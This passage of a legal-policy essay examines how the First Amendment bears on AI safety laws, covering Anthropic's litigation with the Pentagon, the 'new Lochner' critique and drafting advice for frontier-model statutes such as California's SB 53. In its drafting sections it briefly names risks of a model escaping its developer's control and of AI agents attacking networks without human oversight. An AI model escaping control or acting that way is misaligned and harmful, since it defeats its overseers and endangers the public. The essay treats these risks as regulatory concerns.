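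In the Washington case, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute behind that designation covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. It said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and it rejected the retaliation claim.

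Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear it.

Lin's ruling supports the civil-liberties camp's account of how officials behave, but it gives little support to their view of AI outputs. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026) explains that the protected speech was Anthropic's public statements about AI safety. A judge who agreed with Salib that Claude's answers are nobody's speech could have ruled the same way.

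The Washington ruling is closer to what Barthold fears, because the majority treated the values a developer had trained into its model as manipulation of a product. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that Anthropic could also have brought a compelled-speech claim based on *303 Creative*. But a military contract is a poor test of that claim, since a buyer can normally refuse a product that won't do what it wants. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that the California decision gave too little weight to the risk of relying on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

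A less noticed episode bears more directly on safety regulation. In June 2026, while the lawsuits continued, the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that officials cited the risk of the models bypassing their security restrictions, and lifted the controls a few weeks later after agreeing on guardrails with the company. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the controls were a safety decision or a continuation of the quarrel, because the same administration had just tried to cripple the company for criticising it, as Lin later found, though the safety concern may have been entirely genuine.

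### Pressure without a law

Officials can also suppress speech without a statute or a formal order. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

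In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the conduct described in these allegations, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten its business partners to punish or suppress its views. Judges consider the official's tone, her power over the people she addressed, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

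Hegseth's announcement about military contractors pressured Anthropic in a similar way. Government lawyers conceded that it had "no legal effect", according to Law&Crime's *Judge smacks down Pete Hegseth's 'directive'*. A contractor who read the announcement online could not have known that, and had good reason to drop Anthropic at once.

An official could use the same method against a model by hinting to a cloud company that it should stop hosting a chatbot whose answers embarrassed him. *Vullo* would help the developer only if the official was trying to suppress protected speech. If the chatbot's answers are nobody's speech, the developer would have to rely on its users' rights or on its own public statements, if it had made any. This gap is one of the strongest practical reasons to give outputs some protection.

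Constitutional protection would not make government pressure easier to prove, however. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who said the Biden administration had pressed social-media companies to remove their posts lacked standing, because they had not adequately linked the removals to the officials. The NRA had an advantage because the regulator in its case had put some of her advice in writing.

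### What the camp would still allow

FIRE would rely first on existing law, such as the rules against fraud and discrimination. FIRE (2025) says liability should fall on the person who breaks the law rather than on the tool they used. It objected to a Texas bill that would have made developers publish regular risk reports, so it would probably object to duty 4 of the example statute. Its slides for Kentucky legislators, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), advise against regulatory schemes written specially for AI. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) leaves some room for new laws where gaps exist, if they are narrow and focused on conduct.

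Barthold is more specific about what he would accept:

- Government may regulate a developer's cybersecurity, data practices and energy use. This would cover a duty to protect model weights from theft.
- It may forbid a chatbot to claim falsely that it is a licensed doctor or lawyer, and perhaps require it to explain the limits of its advice.
- It may keep sexually explicit conversations from minors. He is also open to a rule against trying to persuade a minor to commit suicide.
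- A duty to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line might pass strict scrutiny, though he objects to letting private plaintiffs enforce it and to making the chatbot end the conversation.

He would reject a New York bill that bars chatbots from giving substantive advice in fields such as medicine and law, because it would stop a model from explaining a statute or surveying treatments. He also rejects a general duty of care for chatbots, arguing that when the product is speech, such a duty is a duty to censor. He would therefore accept Duty 5, if at all, only where the harm did not come from what a model said.

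### The missing discussion of mass-casualty attacks

These concessions concern fraud, discrimination, professional advice and children. None deals with a chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon, which is the danger duty 3 addresses. Barthold mentions illegal weapons and hacking only as topics that companies choose to exclude from their models' answers. In a footnote on superhuman AI, he argues that a more powerful government would just give a hostile machine a better target to take over.

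FIRE does not discuss mass-casualty misuse in its testimony, its 2025 and 2026 statements, or its Kentucky slides either. Lukianoff comes closest when he mentions Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, which he thinks people would have a better chance of defeating if AI were decentralised. Decentralisation might help against a single rogue system, but it makes misuse by people harder to prevent, because a developer cannot supervise or withdraw a model that thousands of people run on their own computers.

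FIRE's principle of punishing the wrongdoer also works badly here. The threat of prison can deter an ordinary fraudster, but someone willing to release a virus may expect to die and so may not be deterred.

The omission does not make their legal position wrong. Some laws survive strict scrutiny, and Barthold accepts that a rule against urging a child to commit suicide might be one of them. By the same reasoning, he could accept a narrow rule against giving out a workable method for making a nerve agent, but he does not take that step. A legislator who reads his paper will therefore learn a lot about which laws he thinks go too far, but very little about what to do instead.

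### Whether viewpoint neutrality would be enough

Salib and colleagues agree with the civil-liberties camp that a ban on AI criticising the government would be unconstitutional. This suggests a compromise in which courts could deny AI outputs full protection but forbid the government to favour one viewpoint over another, as Lessig proposes for what he calls replicants.

The main authority is *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the decision on "fighting words" about race or religion that Lessig relies on. The city had prosecuted a teenager under its ordinance for helping to burn a cross in a Black family's yard. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a government may ban libel but may not ban only libel that criticises the government. He added that St. Paul had let one side of a debate use fighting words but not the other.

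On that reasoning, a state could not punish only the chatbots that criticised the governor, or order all chatbots to praise him. The compromise would prevent the most obvious abuses Barthold describes.

A rule that barred only viewpoint discrimination would leave a large gap, though, because a state could still forbid chatbots to discuss abortion from any side. Scalia's rule also limits distinctions by subject. Within an unprotected category, government may single out some material for the same reason that the whole category is unprotected. It may, for example, limit a ban to the most prurient obscenity, but not to obscenity with a political message. A state could therefore single out nerve-agent methods because they are especially dangerous, but it could not ban discussion of abortion.

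A court might object that *R.A.V.* concerned speech, whereas Salib thinks AI outputs are often nobody's speech. Scalia's opinion in *R.A.V.* partly answers this objection. It contains the flag-burning example that the Court later used in *Chiles*, and Scalia added that a city could not punish burning a flag under a law against dishonouring it. The principle can therefore apply to a physical act when the government objects to the idea behind it, though he was still discussing acts by which people express themselves.

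Even the full rule from *R.A.V.* would not stop a state from banning all chatbots, because the ban would not distinguish between ideas. Courts would also need to ask whether a restriction was much broader than its purpose required. They would do this to some extent under the weak intermediate scrutiny that Atkinson and colleagues propose.

The hardest problem is recognising when a rule that officials call a safety rule discriminates by viewpoint. A ban on "health misinformation that could worsen a pandemic" is meant to save lives and names no opinion, but to enforce it an official would have to decide who was right about masks or vaccines. A ban on "manipulative" answers has the same defect, because people are quicker to notice manipulation in arguments they dislike.

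Under the narrow version of duty 3, by contrast, a chemist can check whether a method would produce a nerve agent without considering what the user thinks of the government. Courts could refuse to uphold a restriction under the more lenient test unless examiners can apply it by measuring a physical danger. The ban on misinformation would then face strict scrutiny.

This would not stop selective enforcement. Lin could identify retaliation because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons online, and a more careful official would keep such reasons private. Full protection helps a developer here because strict scrutiny requires the state to justify the rule even if no one can prove a bad motive. It also makes a rule adopted in good faith harder to defend when the evidence of danger is uncertain.

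If the rule covers only a short list of weapons, with published tests and prompt review by a judge, the compromise would probably prevent most political abuse while letting the rule survive. The civil-liberties camp has the better argument on rules about misinformation, manipulation or extremism, because no examiner can enforce them without taking a side.

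## The charge that speech law is becoming a tool of deregulation

Barthold and FIRE worry about what officials would do if AI outputs had too little constitutional protection. Other critics think businesses already use the First Amendment to escape ordinary economic regulation, and they expect AI companies to do the same. They often compare this with the Supreme Court's use of another constitutional right in a case about bakers.

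### The bakery case

In 1895 New York passed the Bakeshop Act, which limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner, received a $50 fine for asking his employees to work longer, as Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* recounts. He argued that the law took away his liberty without due process, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' hours by five votes to four. The Constitution does not mention a general right to contract, but the majority treated it as part of the liberty that the Fourteenth Amendment protects. It reasoned that a worker has as much right to sell his labour as an employer has to buy it. A state could still restrict that right to protect public health, but the majority saw no reasonable health ground for this limit.

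Three dissenters thought the legislature could reasonably have believed that long hours in bakeries endangered health. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing alone, accused the majority of deciding the case on an economic theory. The Court abandoned this use of the right in the late 1930s, and courts have since generally applied rational basis review to economic regulation. Lawyers now group *Lochner* with *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racial segregation, as a decision judges must not repeat.

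### The new accusation

Justice Stephen Breyer made the comparison in his dissent in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about selling doctors' prescription records to drug marketers. He regarded Vermont's law as ordinary regulation of an industry that government had supervised since at least 1906. He thought that because people do so much through speech, applying heightened scrutiny whenever a regulatory programme burdened it would give judges the main power to choose a law's goals and methods. He would have asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's legitimate aims.

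Justice Elena Kagan, who had joined that dissent, raised the same concern in her dissent in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). SCOTUSblog reported that Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, objected to paying $45 a month to a union he had not joined. The Court held, five to four, that such fees violated the First Amendment. The National Constitution Center's *Has the First Amendment Been Weaponized* quotes Kagan's complaint that the majority was "weaponizing the First Amendment" to let judges intervene in economic policy. "Speech is everywhere," she wrote, so almost all regulation touches it. One of her examples was *NIFLA*, the case about notices in pregnancy centres, which the Court had decided the day before.

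*The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (Kessler and Pozen, 2018) describes widespread accusations that decisions like these had created a "new *Lochner*". Kessler's *The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* shows that this worry did not begin with suits by large corporations. In the 1940s, the Court's liberal justices struck down local taxes on peddling because they burdened Jehovah's Witnesses who sold religious literature. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the majority was repeating the mistakes of the *Lochner* era.

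Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, applied the charge to technology companies in a 2024 essay that the Star Tribune republished. He argued that a protection for unpopular opinion was now being used to attack nearly any law about the movement of information. He mainly criticized *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Court compared automatically ranking posts to the work of newspaper editors. Kagan, herself a critic of the trend, wrote the majority opinion, so critics disagree about which decisions belong to it.

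### How rules for business become rules about speech

*The New Lochner* (Shanor 2016) gives the fullest account of how speech law can become a tool of deregulation. If any use of words counts as speech, a company can find a speech objection to almost any business regulation. Buying a car, for example, involves a conversation, an offer and a written contract, and a tax return is also a document. Shanor adds that this right could defeat more laws than the liberty of contract did in the *Lochner* era, because it would cover every contract as well as the speech that isn't part of a contract, which is most speech.

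Her examples show courts disagreeing about how far to take the argument:

- Washington, D.C., required tour guides to have a licence. A federal appeals court struck the requirement down in 2014, because guides talk for a living.
- A California county banned gun sales at shows on its fairground. An appeals court ruled against the ban in 1997, because offering a gun for sale is commercial speech.
- Ohio required a licence for anyone who publicly offered to buy precious metals. A trial judge thought the dealers would probably win, but an appeals court treated the law as ordinary business licensing and applied rational basis review.

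Shanor also thinks regulation has changed in a way that invites these challenges. Governments increasingly require warnings and disclosures instead of banning products or practices. Congress began requiring health warnings on cigarettes in 1966 but did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco directly until 2009. Tobacco companies fought direct regulation and sometimes accepted warnings as a compromise, but more recently they have challenged warnings under the First Amendment.

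California made a similar change when it followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. In slides FIRE presented to Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) listed risk assessments alongside labels and watermarks as requirements that could conflict with the rule against compelled speech. A legislature that chooses disclosure to avoid a fight over an outright ban may therefore pass a law that is harder to defend in court.

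### Why the argument reaches further for AI

The law in *Sorrell* affected how drug companies marketed their pills, and even a total victory for the companies would have left government free to regulate the pills themselves. A union fee is similarly separate from the work a public employee does. A language model's product, however, consists of words and other symbols. Whether a model writes a poem, transfers money or attacks a hospital's network, it does so by producing a sequence of symbols. If courts treated every such sequence as protected speech, they could review little of the product as ordinary commerce.

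Wu predicted that AI would be the next stage of the dispute and feared that courts would extend the First Amendment to "machine speech". Two other legal scholars, Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, argue that treating AI output as speech would probably prevent courts from treating AI as a product or imposing liability for harmful outputs. They also think it could let companies collect personal information freely, because the information is used to make protected speech. Their point about data resembles the argument in *Sorrell* that restricting data for marketing burdens the marketing.

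Some opponents of regulation welcome the result that Wu fears. *LLMs and SCOTUS*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, offers a "quick Constitutional case for AI laissez-faire." It begins by noting that the Court has been permissive toward economic regulation since the New Deal, citing the 1942 decision that let Congress regulate wheat a farmer grew for his own animals. Given that record, it is hard to see how courts could protect "the Artificial Intelligence industry" from regulation. But the post points out that the leading systems are also called large language models, and that this industry mainly produces words.

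Legal scholar Frederick Schauer would probably call that argument "First Amendment opportunism", his term for using the public's respect for free speech to pursue goals less clearly related to it. Wu quoted him in *How Corporations Hijacked the First Amendment to Evade Regulation*, published in The New Republic. The post's argument depends on relabelling, since calling the industry's products language models does not change what they do.

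Shanor's own examples suggest a limit to the deregulation argument. A bank robber usually demands the money in words, but the First Amendment doesn't protect the robbery. Courts can likewise treat an AI agent's commands to a hospital's network as part of a break-in. The argument is much stronger when an AI's output has an effect only because a person reads it, as with most chatbot answers.

### The need for a dividing line

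The main weakness of the *Lochner* charge is that it describes an effect but gives no test for which claims courts should reject. Nearly every successful First Amendment claim stops some government policy. A judge reviewing duty 3 of the example statute, which restricts dangerous outputs, cannot decide the case on the ground that a win for the developer would be deregulatory.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion in *Sorrell* relied on the constitutional text. It quoted Holmes's remark in *Lochner* that the Constitution does not enact a particular economic philosophy, and added that it does enact the First Amendment. Breyer cited a 1938 decision in support of deference, but a footnote in that decision supports Kennedy, because it allows for closer review when a law appears to violate a specific constitutional prohibition. The First Amendment's text, however, protects only "the freedom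 of speech" and does not settle whether that includes a pharmacy's records or a chatbot's answers.

Critics have proposed several dividing lines, and each works differently for AI.

Breyer thought it mattered that Vermont's law was part of a long-established system for regulating drugs. This reasoning would help an agency regulating AI in medical devices, but it would be less help to California, whose law on frontier models took effect only in 2026.

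*The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) argues that courts should revive distinctions between natural and corporate persons. This would weaken a developer's claim to be the speaker, since nearly all large developers are companies. But chatbot users are natural persons, so they would keep their right to receive information. Supporters of the rule would also have to explain why newspapers keep full protection even though companies usually own them.

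**Data as a commodity.** *Two First Amendment Futures* (2020), an article about privacy law, describes an approach that treats consumer data as a commodity instead of speech. A state could use this approach to defend limits on the personal information that developers collect. It would be less useful for defending duty 3, because a person can read and learn from an answer even if the data behind it were traded as a commodity.

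Lakier, in *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem*, thinks critics have misidentified the mistake in *Lochner*. In her account, the majority ignored the unequal bargaining power of bakers and their employers, and so failed to see that a limit on hours could make bakers freer. She argues that modern courts make a similar mistake when they protect speakers from government but do little for people who lack the money or property to take part in public debate. She wants courts to protect listeners too and take private power into account, rather than weaken protection for commercial speech.

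Lakier's approach could help a state defend the duty to publish a safety plan, because a few companies hold information that the public needs in order to discuss AI. It gives less support to restrictions on AI outputs, because they take information away from listeners. A state defending both kinds of rule could not rely on her theory alone.

### Protection for dissenters

Speech protection for dissenters is hard to separate from protection for companies, though many critics would keep the first strong and reduce the second. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court protected a civil-rights advertisement that supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. had paid a for-profit newspaper to print. If the Court had denied protection because the newspaper was a business, those supporters would have found it harder to reach the public.

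Sullum (2024), in *A Law Professor's Beef With a First Amendment 'Spinning Out of Control'*, accuses Wu of praising protection for dissenters while advancing broad reasons for censorship. He thinks Wu's real complaint is that the law protects too much speech of the wrong kind. His criticism is fair against any rule that lets judges or officials decide which speakers deserve protection. It is less convincing against laws that require a company to disclose facts about its own product, since those laws can give the public more information without silencing anyone.

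The history of commercial speech supports that distinction. In 1976, when the Court first clearly protected advertising, the consumer group Public Citizen represented people who wanted pharmacists to be able to advertise drug prices. By the time of *Sorrell*, the group supported the state's restrictions, as the *Cato Supreme Court Review* article *Sorrell v. IMS Health* points out. The article's author worked for the Washington Legal Foundation, which favours commercial speech rights. The change of sides could mean that Public Citizen had become less committed to free speech, or that the doctrine had begun to serve drug companies more than their customers.

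Shanor emphasises that the Court protected advertising in 1976 because of its value to listeners. A state can use that reasoning to defend a law requiring disclosure of safety-test results, though it works less well for a law requiring forecasts of catastrophe.

### Whether the courts have behaved as critics predicted

Shanor warns that applying the broadest statements in *Sorrell* literally would threaten fraud laws, warning labels and even tax returns. Courts have not gone that far. In the California climate-reporting case, for example, the Ninth Circuit suspended two disclosure duties but left a third in force under a more lenient test.

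Wu warned in July 2024 that a victory for TikTok would help foreign governments manipulate and spy on Americans, but six months later the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) argues that the TikTok decision, along with *Moody* and *Paxton*, has weakened AI companies' speech claims, especially against laws protecting children. He may be too optimistic about *Moody*, which strengthened the claims of companies that select and rank content. But the three cases show that a technology company cannot win just by invoking speech.

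### Who has sued over AI laws

The suits against state AI laws fit the charge fairly well. xAI challenged California's training-data law, Colorado's anti-discrimination law and Minnesota's nudification law. All three regulate how companies build, describe or sell AI products, and none directly restricts political debate. Ben Rashkovich, whose group supports California in the training-data case, told Transformer that one could plausibly say xAI wants no government disclosure requirements for AI at all. He is an opponent of the company, but a court's acceptance of its argument for strict scrutiny would put many other disclosure laws at risk.

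Other cases fit the older picture of the First Amendment as a protection for dissenters. Kohls, who challenged California's election-deepfake laws, is a political satirist. Anthropic is a large company, but it was in the position of a dissenter when it brought its retaliation claim against the Pentagon. A rule that gave corporations little speech protection would have made that claim harder to bring.

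xAI's results also give the charge only limited support, since its one success in court so far is the unexplained order suspending Minnesota's law. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the company's chance of winning the California appeal was "probably pretty low". He still wanted to oppose the suit strongly, because a broad ruling could close off transparency laws in other states and in Congress.

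Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it, which is evidence against the idea that the whole AI industry is trying to use the First Amendment to avoid regulation. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, which made it easier to support a law requiring one. Support for one law is also weak evidence of how a company will treat the next. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, but his company has since become the most active challenger of state AI laws.

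A company's endorsement of a law also doesn't stop other companies from challenging it. If one developer won a facial challenge to SB 53's reporting duties, the ruling would free every developer from them, including Anthropic.

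## How to draft a safety law that survives a speech challenge

Legislators should plan for a lawsuit while they are still drafting. Mark and Scher advise them to assume that courts will give AI strong First Amendment protection, even though courts may give it less. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois contain some clauses to copy and others to avoid.

### Defining the danger

A rule against models that "discuss dangerous biology" would cover a lecture on smallpox, and an official would have to judge the subject of every answer. It is safer to describe what a model can do. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, is concerned with these dangers:

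- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyber-attack by a model without meaningful human supervision, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Rules against cyber-attacks, crimes and escapes by a model regulate what it does, so a state could defend them by citing *Corley*, the DVD-unlocking case. But rules against helping with weapons also cover written answers, and after *Chiles* a legislature cannot turn those answers into conduct just by calling them conduct.

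SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves a safety gap because a developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below it. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller or less advanced models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

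SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Courts already accept preventing harm of this kind as a compelling interest, and the definition leaves out harms such as "extremism", which an official could recognise only by judging ideas. The act also excludes falls in share prices. Otherwise, a chatbot's accurate report of a fraud could count as a billion-dollar harm because investors sold their stock. But the threshold applies to each incident separately, so an AI agent could cause ten accidents, each with 40 deaths and no other injuries, without any of them reaching it.

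Another exclusion covers information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. A state defending duty 3 could use such a clause to answer the objection from *Brown* that it had singled out one medium. But once somebody posts a working method online, the clause would let every chatbot repeat it. The words "substantially similar form" limit the damage a little, because a method that a chatbot assembles from forty scattered papers is not available in that form elsewhere.

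### Putting the evidence in the statute

SB 53's findings give the state a response to the argument from *Sanchez* that it could publicise voluntary reports instead of requiring new ones. According to the findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but some developers' reporting is too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public.

That is the right point to make, but the findings give no examples. They report only "concern" that advanced systems could enable hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A judge who wanted proof of the danger, as the Supreme Court did in *Brown*, would find little in them. A stronger finding would name a test, its date and its result, and explain why a narrower rule would not work, which Massachusetts failed to do in *McCullen*. Gathering such evidence can delay the law, however, and a legislature that waits for conclusive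 proof may not have it until the first attack.

Legislators also need to be careful about the rest of the record. xAI cited testimony as evidence that California wanted to remove bias from training data, but Judge Bernal discounted it because the witness was only a supporter of the bill. If the bill's sponsor had made the same remark, xAI would have had better evidence of a hidden purpose.

### Separating tests from permission

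Duty 2 should require the developer to run the tests and file the scores, and should say expressly that the developer does not need the office's approval. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows how a filing can start to resemble a permit. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Most of the statement is routine information, such as addresses, owners and contacts, but it must also contain "all the information required by the office." An official could keep adding questions for a company he disliked, much as Lakewood's mayor could refuse a permit to a newspaper he disliked. A fixed list of questions in the statute would prevent this, but regulators would have to go back to the legislature whenever they needed a new fact.

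New York also divides the cost of running the scheme among the large developers. They could compare this charge to Minnesota's ink tax, since only a few companies pay it. The state could cite *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), in which the Supreme Court upheld a parade-licence fee meant to cover public expenses. *Cox* supports the state only if the charge doesn't exceed the scheme's actual cost.

If legislators want the power to stop a release, they should limit it to models that do badly on a published test, and add *Freedman*'s deadlines and court review. Mark and Scher suggest modelling the tests on developers' own risk frameworks, which would help the state argue that its rule is narrowly tailored. They cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that narrow tailoring need not be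 perfect.

If a law adopts a company's own standard, the company would struggle to call that standard arbitrary. But this approach gives companies influence over how strict the law is, and a fixed test will miss any danger its designers did not think of.

### Public facts and confidential reports

Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements, to tie those facts to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. They suspect that judges are more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with ones that suggest it is harmful. Much of the transparency report required by SB 53 fits this advice, since it includes a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

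Duty 4 could similarly require a developer to publish "its score on each required test, its current release policy and any reportable incident." That wording should survive under *Sanchez* because the developer would have to report how the model scored, but not whether it thinks the model is safe.

The developer could send its predictions to the regulator instead. SB 53 requires large developers to give the state's emergency office summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The act exempts these summaries from public-records law. This protects trade secrets and keeps useful information from attackers, but the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on child-safety reports shows that confidentiality does not remove the compelled-speech problem.

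California has also lost a case about confidential reports from charities. Sandefur (2021) recounts in *Privacy and Free Speech* that the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, announced in 2012 that charities must identify donors who gave more than $5,000. The state promised confidentiality but accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the reports online. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement, partly because the state had hardly used the reports in its investigations.

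That case concerned the right to associate privately, which risk assessments do not usually threaten, but a developer could still borrow its argument about unused reports. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review incident reports but not risk summaries. A better clause would state who must read each summary and what they must do if it reveals a danger. It could also require companies to hand over only assessments they have already written, which is probably easier to defend than requiring them to compose an opinion. Companies might then avoid putting their most serious concerns in writing.

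SB 53's ban on false statements needs to be narrower. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For sales material, this is an ordinary rule against deception, but it also seems to cover a company's newspaper essay about whether AI is dangerous. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Limiting the ban to statements made to customers, investors and regulators would weaken safety only slightly.

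### Protecting opinions and research

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE expressly forbids officials from enforcing the law based on viewpoint. A clause to do so could read, "The office shall not consider the opinions a model expresses, or a developer's statements about the government, in any decision under this act." This would align the statute with *R.A.V.*, but an official who wanted to punish a critic could still cite safety. The act should therefore also require written reasons for each enforcement decision. Developers could then compare their treatment with that of their rivals, though some will use the records to delay penalties they deserve.

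RAISE exempts accredited colleges in New York to the extent that they do AI research. This exemption is unlikely to cause trouble in a disclosure law. A similar exemption in a limit on publishing model weights would raise the problem from *Sorrell*, and it would not cover independent researchers or company scientists.

Exempting the activity would be safer: "Nothing in this act restricts publishing, teaching or discussing research." Drafters could add a sentence clarifying that releasing a working model's weights does not count as publishing research. The exemption would avoid the prior restraint that Mark and Scher expect if the government tries to enforce secrecy on AI research. But it would also protect a paper on a training method that uses less computing power, which could help someone build a dangerous model below the computing threshold.

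SB 53 also lets outside researchers test a model before the release report is due, because a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it.

### Keeping the rest of the law in force

A severability clause keeps the valid parts of a law in force if a court strikes down another part. SB 53's clause covers applications as well as provisions, so a court could bar the state from enforcing a rule against chatbots but leave it in force against AI agents. New York's clause lists sections, sentences and clauses, but not applications.

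A severability clause works only if the duties left after a court strikes one down make sense by themselves. California's courts consider whether the invalid words are separate in grammar and function, and whether the legislature would have enacted the rest without them. SB 53 and RAISE both put the main duty in one sentence, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. A judge could probably remove the word "publish", but drafters could make this easier by putting the duties to write, follow and publish the framework in separate sections. If a court struck down the publication duty, the developer would still have to follow its framework, though the public could no longer check whether it did.

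A mistake in one state's law can also affect other states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a poorly designed statute can create precedent that makes better ones harder to defend.

### Attaching duties to government contracts

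A state can also bargain for safeguards when it buys AI services. A contract for a chatbot in state hospitals could require the supplier to test the system and filter out methods for making chemical weapons. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court let Congress require libraries to install filters against obscene images if they accepted federal help with internet access.

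The unconstitutional-conditions rule limits this power. Government may decide what its money pays for, but generally may not use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. Congress required groups that received HIV/AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down that condition because it controlled the groups' speech outside the funded programme.

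The hospital contract could therefore control the chatbot that the state buys, but it could not require the company to give its other customers the same answers. The state also could not cancel the contract to punish the company for criticising the governor. The main safety drawback is that the conditions would not cover developers that don't want the state's business or people running downloaded weights at home.

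Federal contracts can also weaken a state safety law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so an agency could use a contract to release a company from some of its duties under SB 53.

### The example statute, revised

The revision below uses these devices. It takes its casualty and damage thresholds for "catastrophic harm" from SB 53. The act would also contain the clauses on viewpoint, research and severability.

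| Duty | First draft | Revision | Probable test and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Register training runs above 10^26 operations with a state office. | Within 30 days of starting such a run, file the company's name, a contact, the start date and the planned number of operations. The office may not reject a complete form. | Rational basis review. It should pass. |
| 2. Testing | Test each model for biological and cyber-attack capability and obtain approval before release. | Run 200 published tasks and file the scores ten days before release. If the model completes 20 or more, the office may sue within those ten days to stop the release. The state must prove a material risk of catastrophic harm, and the court must rule within 30 days. | Testing and filing: intermediate scrutiny at most, and likely to pass. Stopping a release: prior-restraint rules if release is speech, with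 an uncertain result. |
| 3. Outputs | Prevent outputs that materially help mass-casualty attacks. | (a) Take reasonable precautions against AI agents breaking into computers. (b) Take reasonable precautions against giving the public a workable method for making or spreading a listed weapon, unless a similar method is already public. | (a) Rational basis review. It should pass. (b) Strict scrutiny if the answers are protected speech. It would be a close case. |
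| 4. Safety plan | Publish a safety plan. | Publish test scores, the current release policy and reportable incidents. Give the office existing risk assessments in confidence. | Published facts: *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*, and likely to pass. Confidential assessments: possibly strict scrutiny, with an uncertain result. |
| 5. Damages | Pay damages for harm caused by unreasonable design. | Pay for physical injury or property damage if (a) carelessness allowed an AI agent to cause it, or (b) the developer knew its model would give an answer covered by duty 3(b) and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. | (a) Rational basis review. It should pass. (b) Possibly strict scrutiny, but easier to defend than the first draft. |

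Under the revised duty 2, a developer that filed its scores on 1 March could release the model on 11 March unless the office had sued by then. If the office sued on the last day, the court would have to rule by 10 April. The judge would decide whether the model was dangerous, not just whether it had completed 20 tasks. But the office could not stop a model that completed 19, even if its examiners had other reasons to fear it.

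Duty 5(b) follows *Smith v. California* by making liability depend on what the developer knew. On its own, this rule would reward a developer for not looking for flaws. Duty 2 reduces the problem by requiring tests, because a developer that has run them cannot easily claim ignorance of the results.

### Whether careful drafting disguises censorship

A civil-liberties lawyer could object that a legislature with good drafters will find neutral wording to suppress the answers it dislikes. One way to check a law for this is to imagine two models with identical test scores, one that praises the governor and one that attacks him. Revised duties 1 and 2 treat them alike, and an official who treated them differently would violate the viewpoint clause. The law firm Akerman makes a similar point about SB 315, which on its face does not let Illinois decide which models or outputs are good. The firm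 compares the act to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

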